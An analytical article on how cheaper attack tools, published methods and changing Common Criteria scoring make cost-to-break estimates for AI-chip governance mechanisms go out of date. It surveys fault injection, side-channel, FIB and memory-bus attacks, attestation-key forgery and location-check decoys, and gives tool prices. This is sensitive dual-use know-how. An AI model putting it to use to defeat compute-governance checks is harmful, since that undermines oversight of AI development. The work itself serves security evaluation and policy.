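# How cheaper attack tools make cost-to-break estimates for AI chips go out of date

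## What a cost-to-break estimate contains and why it ages

A cost-to-break estimate gives the money an attacker needs to defeat a particular protection on a particular chip, and the date and assumptions behind the figure. For some years the usual figure for tapping the connection between a server's processor and its memory, which is one way to steal the processor's secrets, was around $170,000. In 2025 a team mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026).

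That drop is due partly to ageing and partly to a first figure that was too high. The $170,000 was the purchase price of one commercial memory analyzer, at a time when two similar instruments could be rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month. Chuang and colleagues call the old number "vastly overestimated". But their setup also relied on logic analyzers (instruments that record digital signals) that were old enough to sell cheaply. It worked on DDR5 memory, a newer generation than the earlier attack faced, and it does a smaller job, since it watches only one memory channel. It is impossible to tell from the two totals alone how much each of these things contributed.

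### Why a governance mechanism needs physical protection

A governance mechanism is a function built into an AI accelerator (a chip for AI computation, such as a data-center GPU) that reports on, limits or licenses the chip's use. Designers have proposed versions that count the chip's computation, confirm its location, or disable it when a licence expires.

Most chip security protects the chip's user from somebody else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that the user of an AI chip may be the attacker, and the user has physical access to the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes how this can defeat location checks, in which a server sends the chip a challenge, times the reply, and identifies the chip by a key stored on it. An owner who extracts the key can ship the chip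 elsewhere and leave a decoy to answer in its place.

The cheapest attack may target a part of the server other than the accelerator. Chuang and colleagues attacked the main processor and could then pass the attestation check of Nvidia Confidential Computing (a signed statement that a GPU is running in its protected mode) while the workload ran without protection. An estimate that includes only the cost of defeating the GPU's own defences would leave out this route. Intel (2025), which makes the processor, said the work did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope.

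Attackers differ in budget and in how many chips they want. A smuggler who resells diverted chips must unlock each one for less than the mark-up, and will probably give up early. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects commercial evaders to go mostly after firmware and licence-checking logic, and better-funded private groups to use physical attack tools that anyone can buy. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designs against a covert $1 billion project that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. If the project spent its whole budget on unlocking exactly 10,000 chips, it could afford $100,000 per chip.

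A state can use semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories, and it may not care whether anyone notices the attack. Existing standards give limited guidance on attackers of this kind. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the designers of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware, did not explicitly include nation-state attackers in its scope. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that whenever security researchers had obtained a hardware security module, a hardened device for storing keys, they had been able to break its guarantees. This is one expert's account, but the history of pay-TV smartcards, discussed below, is consistent with it.

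### The families of physical attack

Fault injection disturbs a running chip so that it makes a useful error, such as skipping the check on a licence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey the usual methods, which are a dip in the supply voltage, an irregular clock signal, an electromagnetic pulse and a laser. Voltage and clock disturbances are cheap but imprecise because they affect the whole chip. A laser can flip a single bit, but the attacker has to open the package first. Equipment prices in the survey range from $50 to more than $50,000. Success rates range from 1.4% for voltage and clock disturbances to nearly 100% for lasers, though each rate comes from a different experiment on a different target. A low success rate matters less if the chip survives and the attacker can try again.

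Side-channel analysis recovers secrets from a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing while the chip works normally. It usually leaves no mark.

In probing and circuit editing, the attacker works inside the chip's package, either touching fine needles to the wires to read or override signals, or using a focused ion beam (FIB), a machine that images, cuts and rewires circuits at very small scale. The memory tap in *TEE.fail* applies much the same idea to the circuit board, where the connections are large enough for hobby tools, and adds side-channel analysis of the encrypted data.

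The last family of attacks is imaging and reverse engineering. The attacker photographs a chip layer by layer, with an optical microscope or a scanning electron microscope (SEM), to reconstruct the circuit or read stored data. This normally destroys the chip.

*Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) shows that the families of attack differ greatly in cost and speed. Probing took hours or weeks in a specialized laboratory and destroyed the card's packaging. Fault injection and eavesdropping left the card intact and, once the attacker had prepared the method for one card type, took seconds on the next card of that type. By then, pay-TV pirates had reverse engineered almost every smartcard processor used in European pay-TV. They often started with slow, destructive attacks and used what they learned to build a cheap, quick one. An accelerator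 is far more complicated than a 1990s smartcard, so repeat attacks may take longer than seconds, but attackers would probably still work in the same order.

### The sum

A cost-to-break estimate adds four terms:

cost-to-break = equipment + labour + chips destroyed + access and information

The equipment cost is the lowest price at which an attacker can get use of the equipment, often well below the catalogue price. *Hardware security* (Skorobogatov, 2009), a talk that draws on the analysis of hundreds of chips, lists second-hand purchase, rental and outsourcing among attackers' usual ways of saving money. The labour cost is hours worked times an hourly rate. The cost of destroyed chips is their number times the price of each, which is trivial for smartcards but substantial for accelerators. Access and information costs cover sample chips, documentation, development tools, and any confidential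 material the attacker has to buy or steal. Evaluators using Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying security products, rate an attack's difficulty in points instead of money, as *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (Lomne, 2016) explains.

The price of an attack tool is easily mistaken for the full cost-to-break. *Not Discrete Enough* (2026) compares tools for defeating the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers. A professional logic analyzer costs $1,499, a budget substitute $97 and a small microcontroller about $10, while a newer method needs $0 to $5 of jumper cable. Compared with the $10 option, the newer method saves almost nothing on equipment, but it saves labour because the attacker no longer has to attach probes delicately to every signal line and much of the remaining work runs in software. Both approaches still require someone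 to study the circuit board of each computer model, so the cost-to-break includes those hours as well as the $5 tool.

### The first break and the next chip

Attackers incur these four costs in two phases. In identification, they find a method and show that it works. In exploitation, they repeat the method on another copy of the chip. The first break costs essentially the identification cost, and each further chip costs the exploitation cost.

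The table gives a worked example for an imaginary accelerator. All the numbers are invented, and those for a real chip could be much higher or lower.

| Term | Identification (once) | Exploitation (each further chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $40,000 rented | $300 |
| Labour at $100 an hour | $200,000 (2,000 hours) | $500 (5 hours) |
| Chips destroyed at $30,000 each | $300,000 (10 chips) | $600 (1 chip lost in 50) |
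| Access and information | $60,000 | $100 |
| Total | $600,000 | $1,500 |

An attacker who wants N further chips pays $600,000 + $1,500 × N. That averages $7,500 per chip for 100 chips and $1,560 per chip for 10,000. The same protection is expensive to break for a smuggler with one crate and cheap to break for a billion-dollar project, so an estimate that gives only one of these averages misleads readers concerned with the other case.

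The exploitation cost depends heavily on the design. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from one machine that let them sign forged statements for any other, so each further machine cost them close to nothing. Petrie's design aims to make each further chip expensive to attack. It puts thousands of small security blocks on every accelerator, all of which the attacker would have to defeat again on each chip, and its main version stores no secret worth extracting. Ansari judges that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. This seems reasonable for 2026, but Ansari gives no cost figure, so it is hard to say when it would stop being true.

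### Four ways an estimate ages

An accelerator's circuits stay as they were on the day of manufacture, while the attacker's side of the sum keeps moving.

O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper and that side-channel methods are steadily improving, with some now using machine learning to defeat established defences. Battering RAM, another attack through a device on the memory connection, uses hardware that costs less than $50 (The Hacker News, 2025). For the imaginary accelerator above, though, halving every equipment price cuts the cost of the first break by only about 3% and the cost of each further chip by a tenth. Cheaper tools matter most where equipment makes up most of the cost, or where the old price was too high for whole classes of attacker.

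**Skills spread.** Chip manufacturers use failure analysis to find their own defects, and an attacker can use the same methods to inspect or modify a chip. The survey by Liu and colleagues, a beginner's introduction to fault injection with a price list, is a small sign of this trend. However, Skorobogatov observed in 2009 that attacks had come to require more knowledge because defences had improved, and that properly trained engineers were scarce.

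**Someone publishes the method.** Publication removes most of the identification cost for everyone else. On the invented figures, a smuggler who could never have raised $600,000 now faces a cost nearer $1,500 a chip, even though tool prices haven't changed. For some attackers, the cost may have fallen years before publication. Skorobogatov thought that only a small fraction of hardware-security work is ever published, and doubted that attackers were unaware of what academics announced.

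New attack methods appear over time. Optical fault injection, which uses light to make a chip err, arrived in 2002 and forced manufacturers to add countermeasures and Common Criteria to add evaluation requirements. Engineers had long thought the contents of flash memory were safe from invasive attack, because the tiny stored charges would not survive the opening of the chip, but researchers later read them with an electron microscope. Skorobogatov points out in *Is Hardware Security prepared for unexpected discoveries?* that physicists already knew an electron beam could detect buried charge, and microscopes only had to become sensitive enough. On this account, most new attacks rest on known facts, so it ought to be possible to anticipate them, yet defences have run several years behind.

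Each manufacturing generation shrinks features and adds metal layers, which makes a particular circuit harder to find and reach. Petrie notes that features on the most advanced chips are already smaller than the common gallium ion beams can resolve. These changes partly offset cheaper attack tools, but they mostly help chips that have not been sold yet. A chip already in a data center keeps the feature size it shipped with, whatever ion beams come later.

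### Security erosion

Firmware updates can fix some weaknesses after chips are sold, but not those in the circuits. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption in its existing processors. A fix requires new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for that. This is partly because Intel had already dropped, in part for performance reasons, an older design that resisted this class of attack. For accelerators, the equivalent fix could mean replacing millions of chips.

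The smartcard industry calls the resulting decline security erosion, meaning that a product becomes less resistant to attack during its life even though the product itself stays the same. *Managing the risk for chip-based documents* (2022), from the industry's European trade association, Eurosmart, attributes it to long product lives combined with attackers who gain expertise and a broader range of tools. Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification of chip-based identity documents* (2020) gives the example of a passport chip whose software enters use one year after certification, goes into new passports for three years, and stays in the last of those passports for ten, so the certificate has to cover fourteen years. Many governments started to worry about this only in 2017, when a flaw known as ROCA was found in chips already inside identity documents.

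O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" as making tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker, and "tamper-resistant" as pushing the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all. Because both definitions depend on attackers' budgets, cheaper attack tools can move a chip from the first category to the second even if the chip itself hasn't changed.

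A cost-to-break estimate needs a date because it applies only to the time when it was made. The European certificates that Eurosmart described in 2020 had the same limit, since they showed only that a product met the requirements on the day of certification. Without a date, readers can't look up which tools were on sale, what they cost, or which methods were public at the time, so they can't tell whether the estimate has become outdated or was wrong from the start. Before the memory attacks of 2025, operators of systems that relied on protected processors often responded to concerns about physical attacks by saying that such attacks required a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment.

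## Recording a baseline: how evaluators score an attack, and how the scoring table has changed

Anyone revising a cost-to-break estimate years later has to know what went into the original. The nearest thing to an established format for recording this is the method that Common Criteria evaluators use on smartcards. They give points for each kind of effort an attack needs and call the total the attack potential. The version history in Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) goes back to 2002, and the successive versions show how evaluators' view of attack tools has changed.

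JHAS, a European expert group, maintains the scoring method. According to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, its members come from certification bodies, test laboratories, developers and end users. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the EU's own edition, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). It follows the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which sets out how European certification bodies jointly interpret the standard.

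The points below come from ENISA's February 2025 draft of version 2. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 binding for certifications that started on or after 29 December 2025 and let those already under way finish on the earlier version. ENISA's download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final file dated 16 December 2025. According to the draft, changes were possible before adoption, so anyone scoring a chip now should take the values from the December file.

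### Six factors in two phases

The method splits an attack into identification and exploitation, as in the cost sum above, and the evaluator scores both phases.

Elapsed time is the time-to-break, sorted into bands. For expertise, a proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings as a manual explains, while an expert can invent a method or adapt one to a new chip. Knowledge depends on how closely the developer guards the information the attacker needs. For instance, the developer shares restricted information with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, and normally keeps critical information within small internal teams. Access mostly means the number of sample chips. Equipment is standard (available from a nearby shop or as a download), specialized (available with more effort, such as a probing station) or bespoke (specially made, controlled in distribution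 or very expensive). The open samples factor covers special copies of the chip that run test software with some protections off, as well as copies whose secrets the evaluator already knows.

| Factor and levels | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: under an hour / a day / a week / a month; over a month / four months | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3; 5 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6; 8 / 10 |
| Expertise: layman / proficient / expert / experts in several fields | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
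| Knowledge: public / restricted / sensitive / critical / critical+ | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 9 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 / not practical |
| Samples: under 10 / under 30 / under 100 / over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Equipment: none / standard / specialized / bespoke / several bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Open samples: public or none / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 5 / 9 | not applicable |

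The scoring table gives more points for time, samples and equipment in exploitation than in identification, which favours designs that make each additional copy hard to attack. A package that is difficult to open can add up to 2 points in identification and 4 in exploitation, if the manufacturer has declared it part of the product under test. An accelerator's package usually holds memory stacks beside the processor and is easy to ruin, so it might earn some of these points.

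The evaluator assumes that a different person carries out the exploitation, using a script that the first attacker wrote. ENISA calls this the worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share their methods. If the first attack yields a master key common to all copies, exploitation adds no points to the score. The attestation key in *TEE.fail* had much the same effect as a master key.

Some entries count as "not practical", which puts the attack in the top band regardless of the total for the other factors. In ENISA's example, a card has individual keys that the operator deactivates within days of a reported loss, so an extraction that takes a week is useless. An attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile against a card with system-wide keys. A governance mechanism is probably closer to the second card even if every chip has its own key, because the attacker is often the owner and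 will not report the chip as lost.

Evaluators seldom carry out the whole attack. ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip. The evaluator may show that part of a key leaks, then argue how the rest would follow. The effort for exploitation is often estimated too. The scoring table's row for more than four months applies only if measurements support the extrapolation, and a lucky success does not count. A baseline taken from such a report therefore mixes measured and inferred numbers, so it helps to know which ones were measured.

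### From points to bands

The evaluator adds the scores for the two phases, and the easiest successful attack determines the product's rating. A product with a total of 0 to 15 gets no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means it resists attackers with basic attack potential, 21 to 24 means enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 means moderate, and 31 or more means high. These bands have not changed since at least 2013.

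The bands matter commercially because they help determine certification grades. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), the listing for a draft European standard on tamper-resistant chips, matches moderate attack potential with the grade AVA_VAN.4 and high with AVA_VAN.5, the two most demanding grades of vulnerability testing in Common Criteria. The difference between 30 and 31 points can decide whether a product gets AVA_VAN.5.

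Schröder rated several attacks on theoretical chip designs on behalf of JHAS in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, which gives a sense of typical scores. A probing attack scored 23, with 13 points for identification (under a month, an expert, knowledge of the card's commands, specialized equipment) and 10 for exploitation (under a week, a proficient attacker, the same equipment). A fault-injection attack got identical scores. Power analysis, a form of side-channel analysis, scored 27 because the evaluator's use of open samples added 4 points.

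The fault-injection example also shows how much the score depends on judgement. Schröder gives a microscope and a photo flash as example tools but scores the equipment as specialized, while the 2013 tool table lists flash lights and low-end microscopes as standard. If the equipment were scored as standard, the same attack would total 19, one band lower.

### Points are not money

The scoring method uses prices only to sort tools into classes, not to calculate the cost of an attack. A tool that costs up to €10,000 is standard, one between €10,000 and €200,000 is specialized, and anything more expensive is bespoke. ENISA notes that these figures are "not the cost of an attack", only the market price of each tool, new or refurbished. A bespoke rating therefore doesn't mean that the attack costs at least €200,000.

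An attack's score may also not change in proportion to its cost. If the price of a FIB falls from €210,000 to €190,000, the tool moves down a class and the total drops by 4 points, although the buyer saves only €20,000. A further fall to €15,000 doesn't change the score. Evaluators usually count only the most expensive class of equipment, so an attack that needs a probing station and an expensive oscilloscope may score the same as one that needs either alone.

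The method has a similar problem with labour, since it scores elapsed time and does not count wages. Identification for the imaginary accelerator in the previous section took 2,000 hours, which is about a year for one engineer or five weeks for ten. The scores for the two cases differ by at most one point.

The method fits accelerators worst in how it scores sample chips. The imaginary attacker destroyed ten chips worth $300,000, half the cost of the first break, but these add only one point to the score, and nine chips would have added none. This is reasonable for smartcards, but for accelerators it means the score barely reflects the cost of samples, which is a real barrier to small attackers.

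The total also doesn't depend on how many chips the attacker wants to unlock. It adds the score for identifying an attack once to the score for exploiting it once, so a baseline should give both subtotals as well as the sum. An attack that scores 17 for identification and 14 for exploitation has the same total, 31, as one that scores 27 and 4, but the second is much more dangerous once someone has found it.

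Despite these limits, points have some advantages over money. They do not depend on wages or exchange rates, and the laboratory has to justify each value. The developer can challenge these values, and if the two disagree, the certification body decides.

### How the tool table changed between 2013 and 2025

The method comes with a list of tools and their classes. The table below compares three versions, from Common Criteria (May 2013), the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (June 2020), and ENISA (February 2025).

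| | May 2013 | June 2020 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-end FIB | bespoke | specialized | specialized |
| High-end FIB | bespoke | bespoke | bespoke |
| Low-end SEM | bespoke | specialized | specialized |
| High-end SEM | bespoke | bespoke | bespoke |
| Electromagnetic fault bench | no entry | specialized | specialized |
| Price lines between classes | none | €10,000 and €200,000 | €10,000 and €200,000 |
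| Renting a bespoke tool | no effect on score | may lower the class | may lower the class |
| Several similar specialized benches | no extra points | 1 extra point | 1 extra point |

The change to FIBs and SEMs is weaker evidence than it looks that they got cheaper between 2013 and 2020. The 2013 table had a single entry for each and no price thresholds, so an old, cheap machine got the same class as a new one. Some of the reclassification may be a finer distinction that evaluators could have made earlier. The old $170,000 figure for tapping a server's memory raised the same problem.

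The rule on renting changed more clearly. The 2013 Common Criteria rule was that "Equipment can always be rented but the same quotation applies", so an attacker who rented a FIB for one afternoon scored the same as one who bought it. Since 2020, the evaluator may reconsider classing equipment as bespoke, depending on what is available to rent and what the attacker has to do with it. The newer rule is closer to how attackers behave, but it leaves the decision to the evaluator, so two careful evaluators could score the same rented machine 4 points apart.

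All 32 tools in the 2020 list have the same class in the 2025 list, and the two price boundaries are also unchanged. In May 2026, O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, still gave them as €10,000 and €200,000. Both editions include a commitment to regular updates that follow the equipment market. Perhaps no tool on the list crossed a price boundary in those five years, but at least one entry suggests that the list lags behind the market. Electromagnetic fault benches are still classed as specialized, although some kits now cost less than €10,000. This may be partly because a complete bench also includes other equipment, such as a positioning stage and an oscilloscope. An evaluator who goes by price could still put a cheap bench in the standard class.

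Some revisions raise scores. Open samples that the developer guarded as sensitive earned 4 points in 2013 and earn 5 in 2025, while critical ones went from 6 to 9. The row for more than four months did not exist in 2013 and can now add up to 3 points across the two phases. Schröder's power-analysis example would rise from 27 to 28 under the current table if its open samples count as sensitive. A baseline therefore has to name the version of the table behind its score, or a later reader could mistake a change in the rules for a change in the attack.

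### One attack, three scores

Suppose an attacker uses a focused ion beam (FIB) to cut a circuit that enforces a licence. Finding the method takes an expert more than a month and requires a bespoke machine and documents that the manufacturer shares under a non-disclosure agreement. Repeating the attack on another chip takes an expert under a week on the same kind of machine. The attack needs fewer than ten samples, and there are no open samples. The three columns show this attack as the scoring table and the skill requirement change.

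| | Bespoke FIB, expert | FIB now specialized, expert | Specialized tool, proficient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: over a month | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Identification: expertise | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Identification: restricted knowledge | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Identification: equipment | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploitation: under a week | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Exploitation: expertise | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Exploitation: equipment | 6 | 4 | 4 |
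| Total | 31, high | 27, moderate | 22, enhanced-basic |

The chip is the same in all three columns. The fall from 31 to 27 could come from a second-hand machine selling for less than €200,000, or from an evaluator applying the 2020 rule on renting and lowering the class by one step. Either alone would take the product out of the top band.

The fall to 22 is harder to justify. ENISA uses the FIB station as its example of a tool that needs an expert to operate it, even when the attack itself is simple and well described. It also expects the scores for expertise and equipment to be consistent. Hiring an operator along with the machine does not lower the expertise score, because the operator's skill counts towards it. So as long as the attack needs a FIB, 27 is about as low as the score should go unless the time or information required also falls. The third column becomes realistic once the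 same job can be done with a tool that a trained user can run from its manual. If that tool were an electromagnetic fault bench and the evaluator classed it as standard, the total would drop another 4 points to 18, which is only basic.

A money estimate treats a hired operator quite differently. Skill that would take years to acquire becomes part of an hourly rental rate, which an attacker with money but no expertise can pay. This is one reason to record both a score and a cost, since a change can show up in either one without showing up in the other.

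### When the effort of inventing an attack stops counting

The time and expertise that went into developing an attack count towards its identification score until a date set by the certification body. After that date they earn no points, and the 2024 Joint Interpretation Library text calls the attack "mature". The 2013 version left the date to the certification body alone. Later versions add a step in which JHAS, or now the EU certification scheme, agrees a common date. The rule sets no fixed period for how long development effort counts.

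The effect on a score can be sudden. Suppose that, in the example above, most of the identification time went into inventing the method, and that applying the finished method to this chip takes under a week. Once the attack is mature, elapsed time for identification falls from 5 points to 2, and the total falls from 31 to 28. The product drops out of the top band, even though no tool became cheaper and nobody learned anything new on the day the score changed. The knowledge probably spread gradually over the preceding years, but to someone tracking scores over time, this looks like a step change in attack cost.

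Similarly, the evaluator may count software that the attacker writes along the way as bespoke equipment, or as time and expertise, but must not count it again in the exploitation phase. Adapting the software to the chip under test earns points in the identification phase.

Laboratories also have to distinguish between techniques they developed in-house and techniques that outsiders can get. ENISA wants the score to show how hard the attack would be for someone outside the laboratory, because otherwise a laboratory's private techniques could make every product look weak. The score is therefore a poor guide to what a state with private techniques of its own could do, and a cost-to-break estimate needs a separate, lower figure for that attacker.

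Outside certification there is no official date, so anyone estimating the cost of breaking an accelerator has to choose one. The obvious choice is the date a working method was published. It makes sense to calculate two identification costs, one that includes inventing the method and one that does not, and to state which one the headline figure uses.

### How well the method fits an accelerator

AI accelerators are very different from smartcards. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, has listed problems with applying the smartcard method to larger processors. Smartcards often protect a key that many cards share, so losing one key compromises all of those cards. Many larger chips have a unique key each, so losing one key breaks only one device, unless the attacker finds an easy way to recover the others.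 Larger chips also run far more software, and their manufacturers often patch it. Most of them are connected to networks, so attackers are more interested in remote attacks than physical ones.

The method also handles chains of attacks badly, because it scores an attack path as a whole. O'Donoghue gives the example of a break of Qualcomm's trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a phone's processor, which needed four separate vulnerabilities. Each one alone scores 6 to 8 points for identification, with one expert, one sample and standard equipment. If the four together took an expert more than a month, identification would score 11 points, only 3 to 5 more than for one of them. Yet O'Donoghue reports that successful remote breaks of such environments in the field are rare and almost always use several vulnerabilities, so needing a chain seems to be a real obstacle in practice.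 This matters for governance mechanisms if commercial evaders start with the firmware, as Ansari expects.

A score of 20 means different things in the smartcard method and in the general Common Criteria method, which is used for other products. The general method does not score identification and exploitation separately, and it gives up to 19 points for elapsed time, while the smartcard method gives at most 6 for identification and 10 for exploitation.

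An attacker may also be able to practise on what ENISA calls a sibling product, which is on open sale and shares features with the product under test but has fewer protections switched on. The points for open samples then fall to zero, or to 2 if it takes some effort to discover that the sibling is a useful substitute. For example, a governance mechanism on a data-center accelerator might share its security circuits with a much cheaper consumer graphics card. The accelerator's high price would then protect it much less than the cost sum suggests, because the attacker could destroy cheap cards during identification and save the accelerator for the end.

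The method is still useful for accelerators because its list of factors is a good checklist and it scores the two phases separately, as an estimate for a large attacker must. The total is less trustworthy, and I would be wary of any accelerator estimate that gave only the band.

### What to record

The score and the cost-to-break estimate rest on the same facts, and anyone who revises them later will need those facts more than the result. The record should include at least the following, with a date on each entry.

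- Tool model, including the maker and year of manufacture. "FIB" is not enough, because a low-end and a high-end machine differ by 4 points.
- Purchase price, with the currency, the seller and whether the tool was new or refurbished. A price close to €10,000 or €200,000 deserves a note, since a small change will move the tool into another class.
- Rental rate, whether it includes an operator, and whether the owner of the machine would accept this kind of job from a stranger.
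- Hours of work and elapsed time, separately for identification and exploitation, with a mark against every figure that is an extrapolation. It is also worth noting how much of the work AI agents did. O'Donoghue lists them as a new topic in estimating how long it takes to find a software vulnerability, and hours that depend on them may go out of date faster than the rest.
- Skill level and field, and whether the attacker had the skill or hired it.
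- Samples used and destroyed, their price, and any cheaper sibling product that could have replaced them.
- Process node and package type, because a tool price on its own does not carry over to a newer chip.
- Information assumed, such as documents, keys or open samples, and who held each item at the time. One leak can turn restricted or sensitive information into public information, and then the points for it disappear.
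- The version of the scoring table, the subtotal for each phase, and whether the effort of inventing the attack was still counting.

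## Tracking the price of fault-injection and side-channel kits

Equipment is usually the easiest part of a baseline to keep up to date, because makers publish prices and researchers often report what they paid. Choosing which two prices to compare is harder. For the most common attack kits, the price of the cheapest option fell from about $20,000 to a few hundred dollars around 2014 and has barely changed since, so comparing only the first and last prices would wrongly suggest a steady decline.

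### Power-analysis and glitching kits

In 2014 the engineer Colin O'Flynn entered a hardware competition with ChipWhisperer, an open-source kit for power analysis (side-channel analysis of a chip's power use) and glitching (fault injection through the supply voltage or the clock). The project's page, *ChipWhisperer* (2014), lists commercial tools at "$20k+" and the parts for a self-built kit at about $300 to $400, including a $200 circuit board, the most expensive item.

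Both figures are rough. O'Flynn gave the $20,000 as a round number while presenting a cheaper rival, and did not say which tools it covered. Hackaday, which ran the competition, wrote that a new car could cost less than the set-ups in academic papers. That price would be of the same order of magnitude, but it is probably not independent of O'Flynn's figure. The $300 to $400 leaves out the hours needed to build the kit.

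Much of the saving came from better measurement rather than cheaper parts. *Power Analysis for Cheapskates* (O'Flynn, 2013) describes a test board with a 24 MHz clock. Earlier work had found that recording fewer than 250 million samples a second (MS/s) was useless against it, so an attacker needed a fast oscilloscope. O'Flynn synchronized the sampling with the board's clock, and the attack succeeded at 24 MS/s. Someone who tracked only the price of fast oscilloscopes would have missed this saving.

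O'Flynn's company, NewAE Technology, now sells several versions. The main research version, the Husky, costs $640 on its sales page, *ChipWhisperer-Husky*, but $579 in an older comparison table on the same page. The simpler Lite costs $340 on its own page, *ChipWhisperer-Lite XMEGA*, and $300 in the older table. The smallest board, the Nano, costs $50 both in that table and on its own page, *ChipWhisperer-Nano*, but the company says its limited triggering makes it mainly a training tool. Liu and colleagues looked up prices in June 2025 and gave $600 for a ChipWhisperer, probably the Husky, and $50 for a small glitching board called PicoGlitcher.

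The Husky and the Lite have become 11% and 13% more expensive. Some of that is probably general inflation. The older table has no date, so it doesn't show how fast prices rose.

The kits have also improved. The Husky samples at up to 200 MS/s with 12-bit precision, compared with 105 MS/s and 10 bits for the Lite, and it has functions that NewAE used to sell only in a more expensive model. But at current prices both boards cost about $3.20 per MS/s, so sampling speed has not become cheaper from one model to the next.

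### Electromagnetic and laser tools

An electromagnetic injector fires a short pulse from a small coil held over the chip, usually without opening the package. Liu and colleagues list prices from $4,000, for NewAE's commercial ChipSHOUTER, to more than $10,000, a figure from a 2019 conference talk. O'Flynn (2023) published an open design that costs under $50 to build from off-the-shelf parts, and used it to attack an encryption engine and a small processor, both running on the same programmable chip.

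The $4,000 ChipSHOUTER and cheap designs like the $50 one have been available side by side for years. O'Flynn notes that most researchers use commercial injectors because the voltages are dangerous, so buyers are probably paying partly for safety. Cheap designs also existed before the $50 one. Liu and colleagues cite low-cost injectors from 2017, 2020 and 2022, and the ChipSHOUTER still cost $4,000 in 2025.

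Lasers have the widest price range. Liu and colleagues put a laboratory bench at more than $50,000 and a low-cost set-up that Hackaday described in 2024 at $500. Yet the first optical fault attack, in 2002, used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer, and it caused random faults. In 2017, researchers used a million-dollar X-ray beam to hit a single transistor. Over these years the price depended far more on the precision of the fault than on the date.

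Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, built a cheaper second laser bench alongside its high-end one. According to Ledger's *Mounting a low-cost laser bench* (2022), the engineers replaced the microscope optics with a simple lens in a 3D-printed holder and added an inexpensive camera. They wanted the cheaper bench for attacks that they had already found on the better one and that did not need the laser spot to be positioned as exactly. A cost-to-break estimate therefore needs separate equipment prices for the identification phase, which used the expensive bench, and the exploitation phase, which used the cheap one.

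Ledger does not give a total cost for the bench, and the engineers reused a motorized stage and a laser source, which was the most expensive part. The bench shows which components an attacker can do without, but it can't go into a price record.

The table puts the dated prices together.

| Capability | Date of price | Tool | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power analysis and glitching | 2014 | Commercial tools | $20,000 or more |
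| Power analysis and glitching | 2014 | ChipWhisperer, self-built | $300 to $400 in parts |
| Power analysis and glitching | Older list, undated | Husky / Lite / Nano | $579 / $300 / $50 |
| Power analysis and glitching | 2026 | Husky / Lite / Nano | $640 / $340 / $50 |
| Glitching | 2025 | PicoGlitcher | $50 |
| Electromagnetic pulses | 2019 | High-end commercial injector | $10,000 or more |
| Electromagnetic pulses | 2023 | O'Flynn's open design | Under $50 in parts |
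| Electromagnetic pulses | 2025 | ChipSHOUTER | $4,000 |
| Light | 2002 | Flashgun and laser pointer | $38 |
| Light | 2022 | Laboratory laser bench | $50,000 or more |
| Light | 2024 | Low-cost laser set-up | $500 |

### The halving time

A common way to summarize falling prices is the halving time, the number of years in which a price drops by half:

h = years / log2(old price / new price)

The logarithm is the number of times the price has halved. The price fell from $20,000 for the commercial tools of 2014 to $640 for the Husky of 2026, a ratio of 31.25, or 4.97 halvings. Over 12 years, this gives a halving time of h = 12 / 4.97, or about 2.4 years.

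A price that halves every 2.4 years is a poor description of the history, although the arithmetic is right. At that rate, the cheapest adequate kit would have cost about $3,600 in 2020, but anyone willing to build one could have had it for $400 in 2014. The same rate would bring the Husky down to about $150 by 2031, although its price has been going up.

The halving time depends heavily on the starting point. From the self-built kit of 2014, at about $350, to today's Lite at $340, it is nearly 300 years, which means there is no trend. The Husky's price rose between its two data points, so it has no halving time. The price of power analysis and glitching equipment therefore fell suddenly because of a new tool, ChipWhisperer, then stayed flat or rose slightly for 12 years. A $20,000 budget set just before ChipWhisperer appeared would soon have been more than fifty times too high, while a $350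 budget set just afterwards would still be about right.

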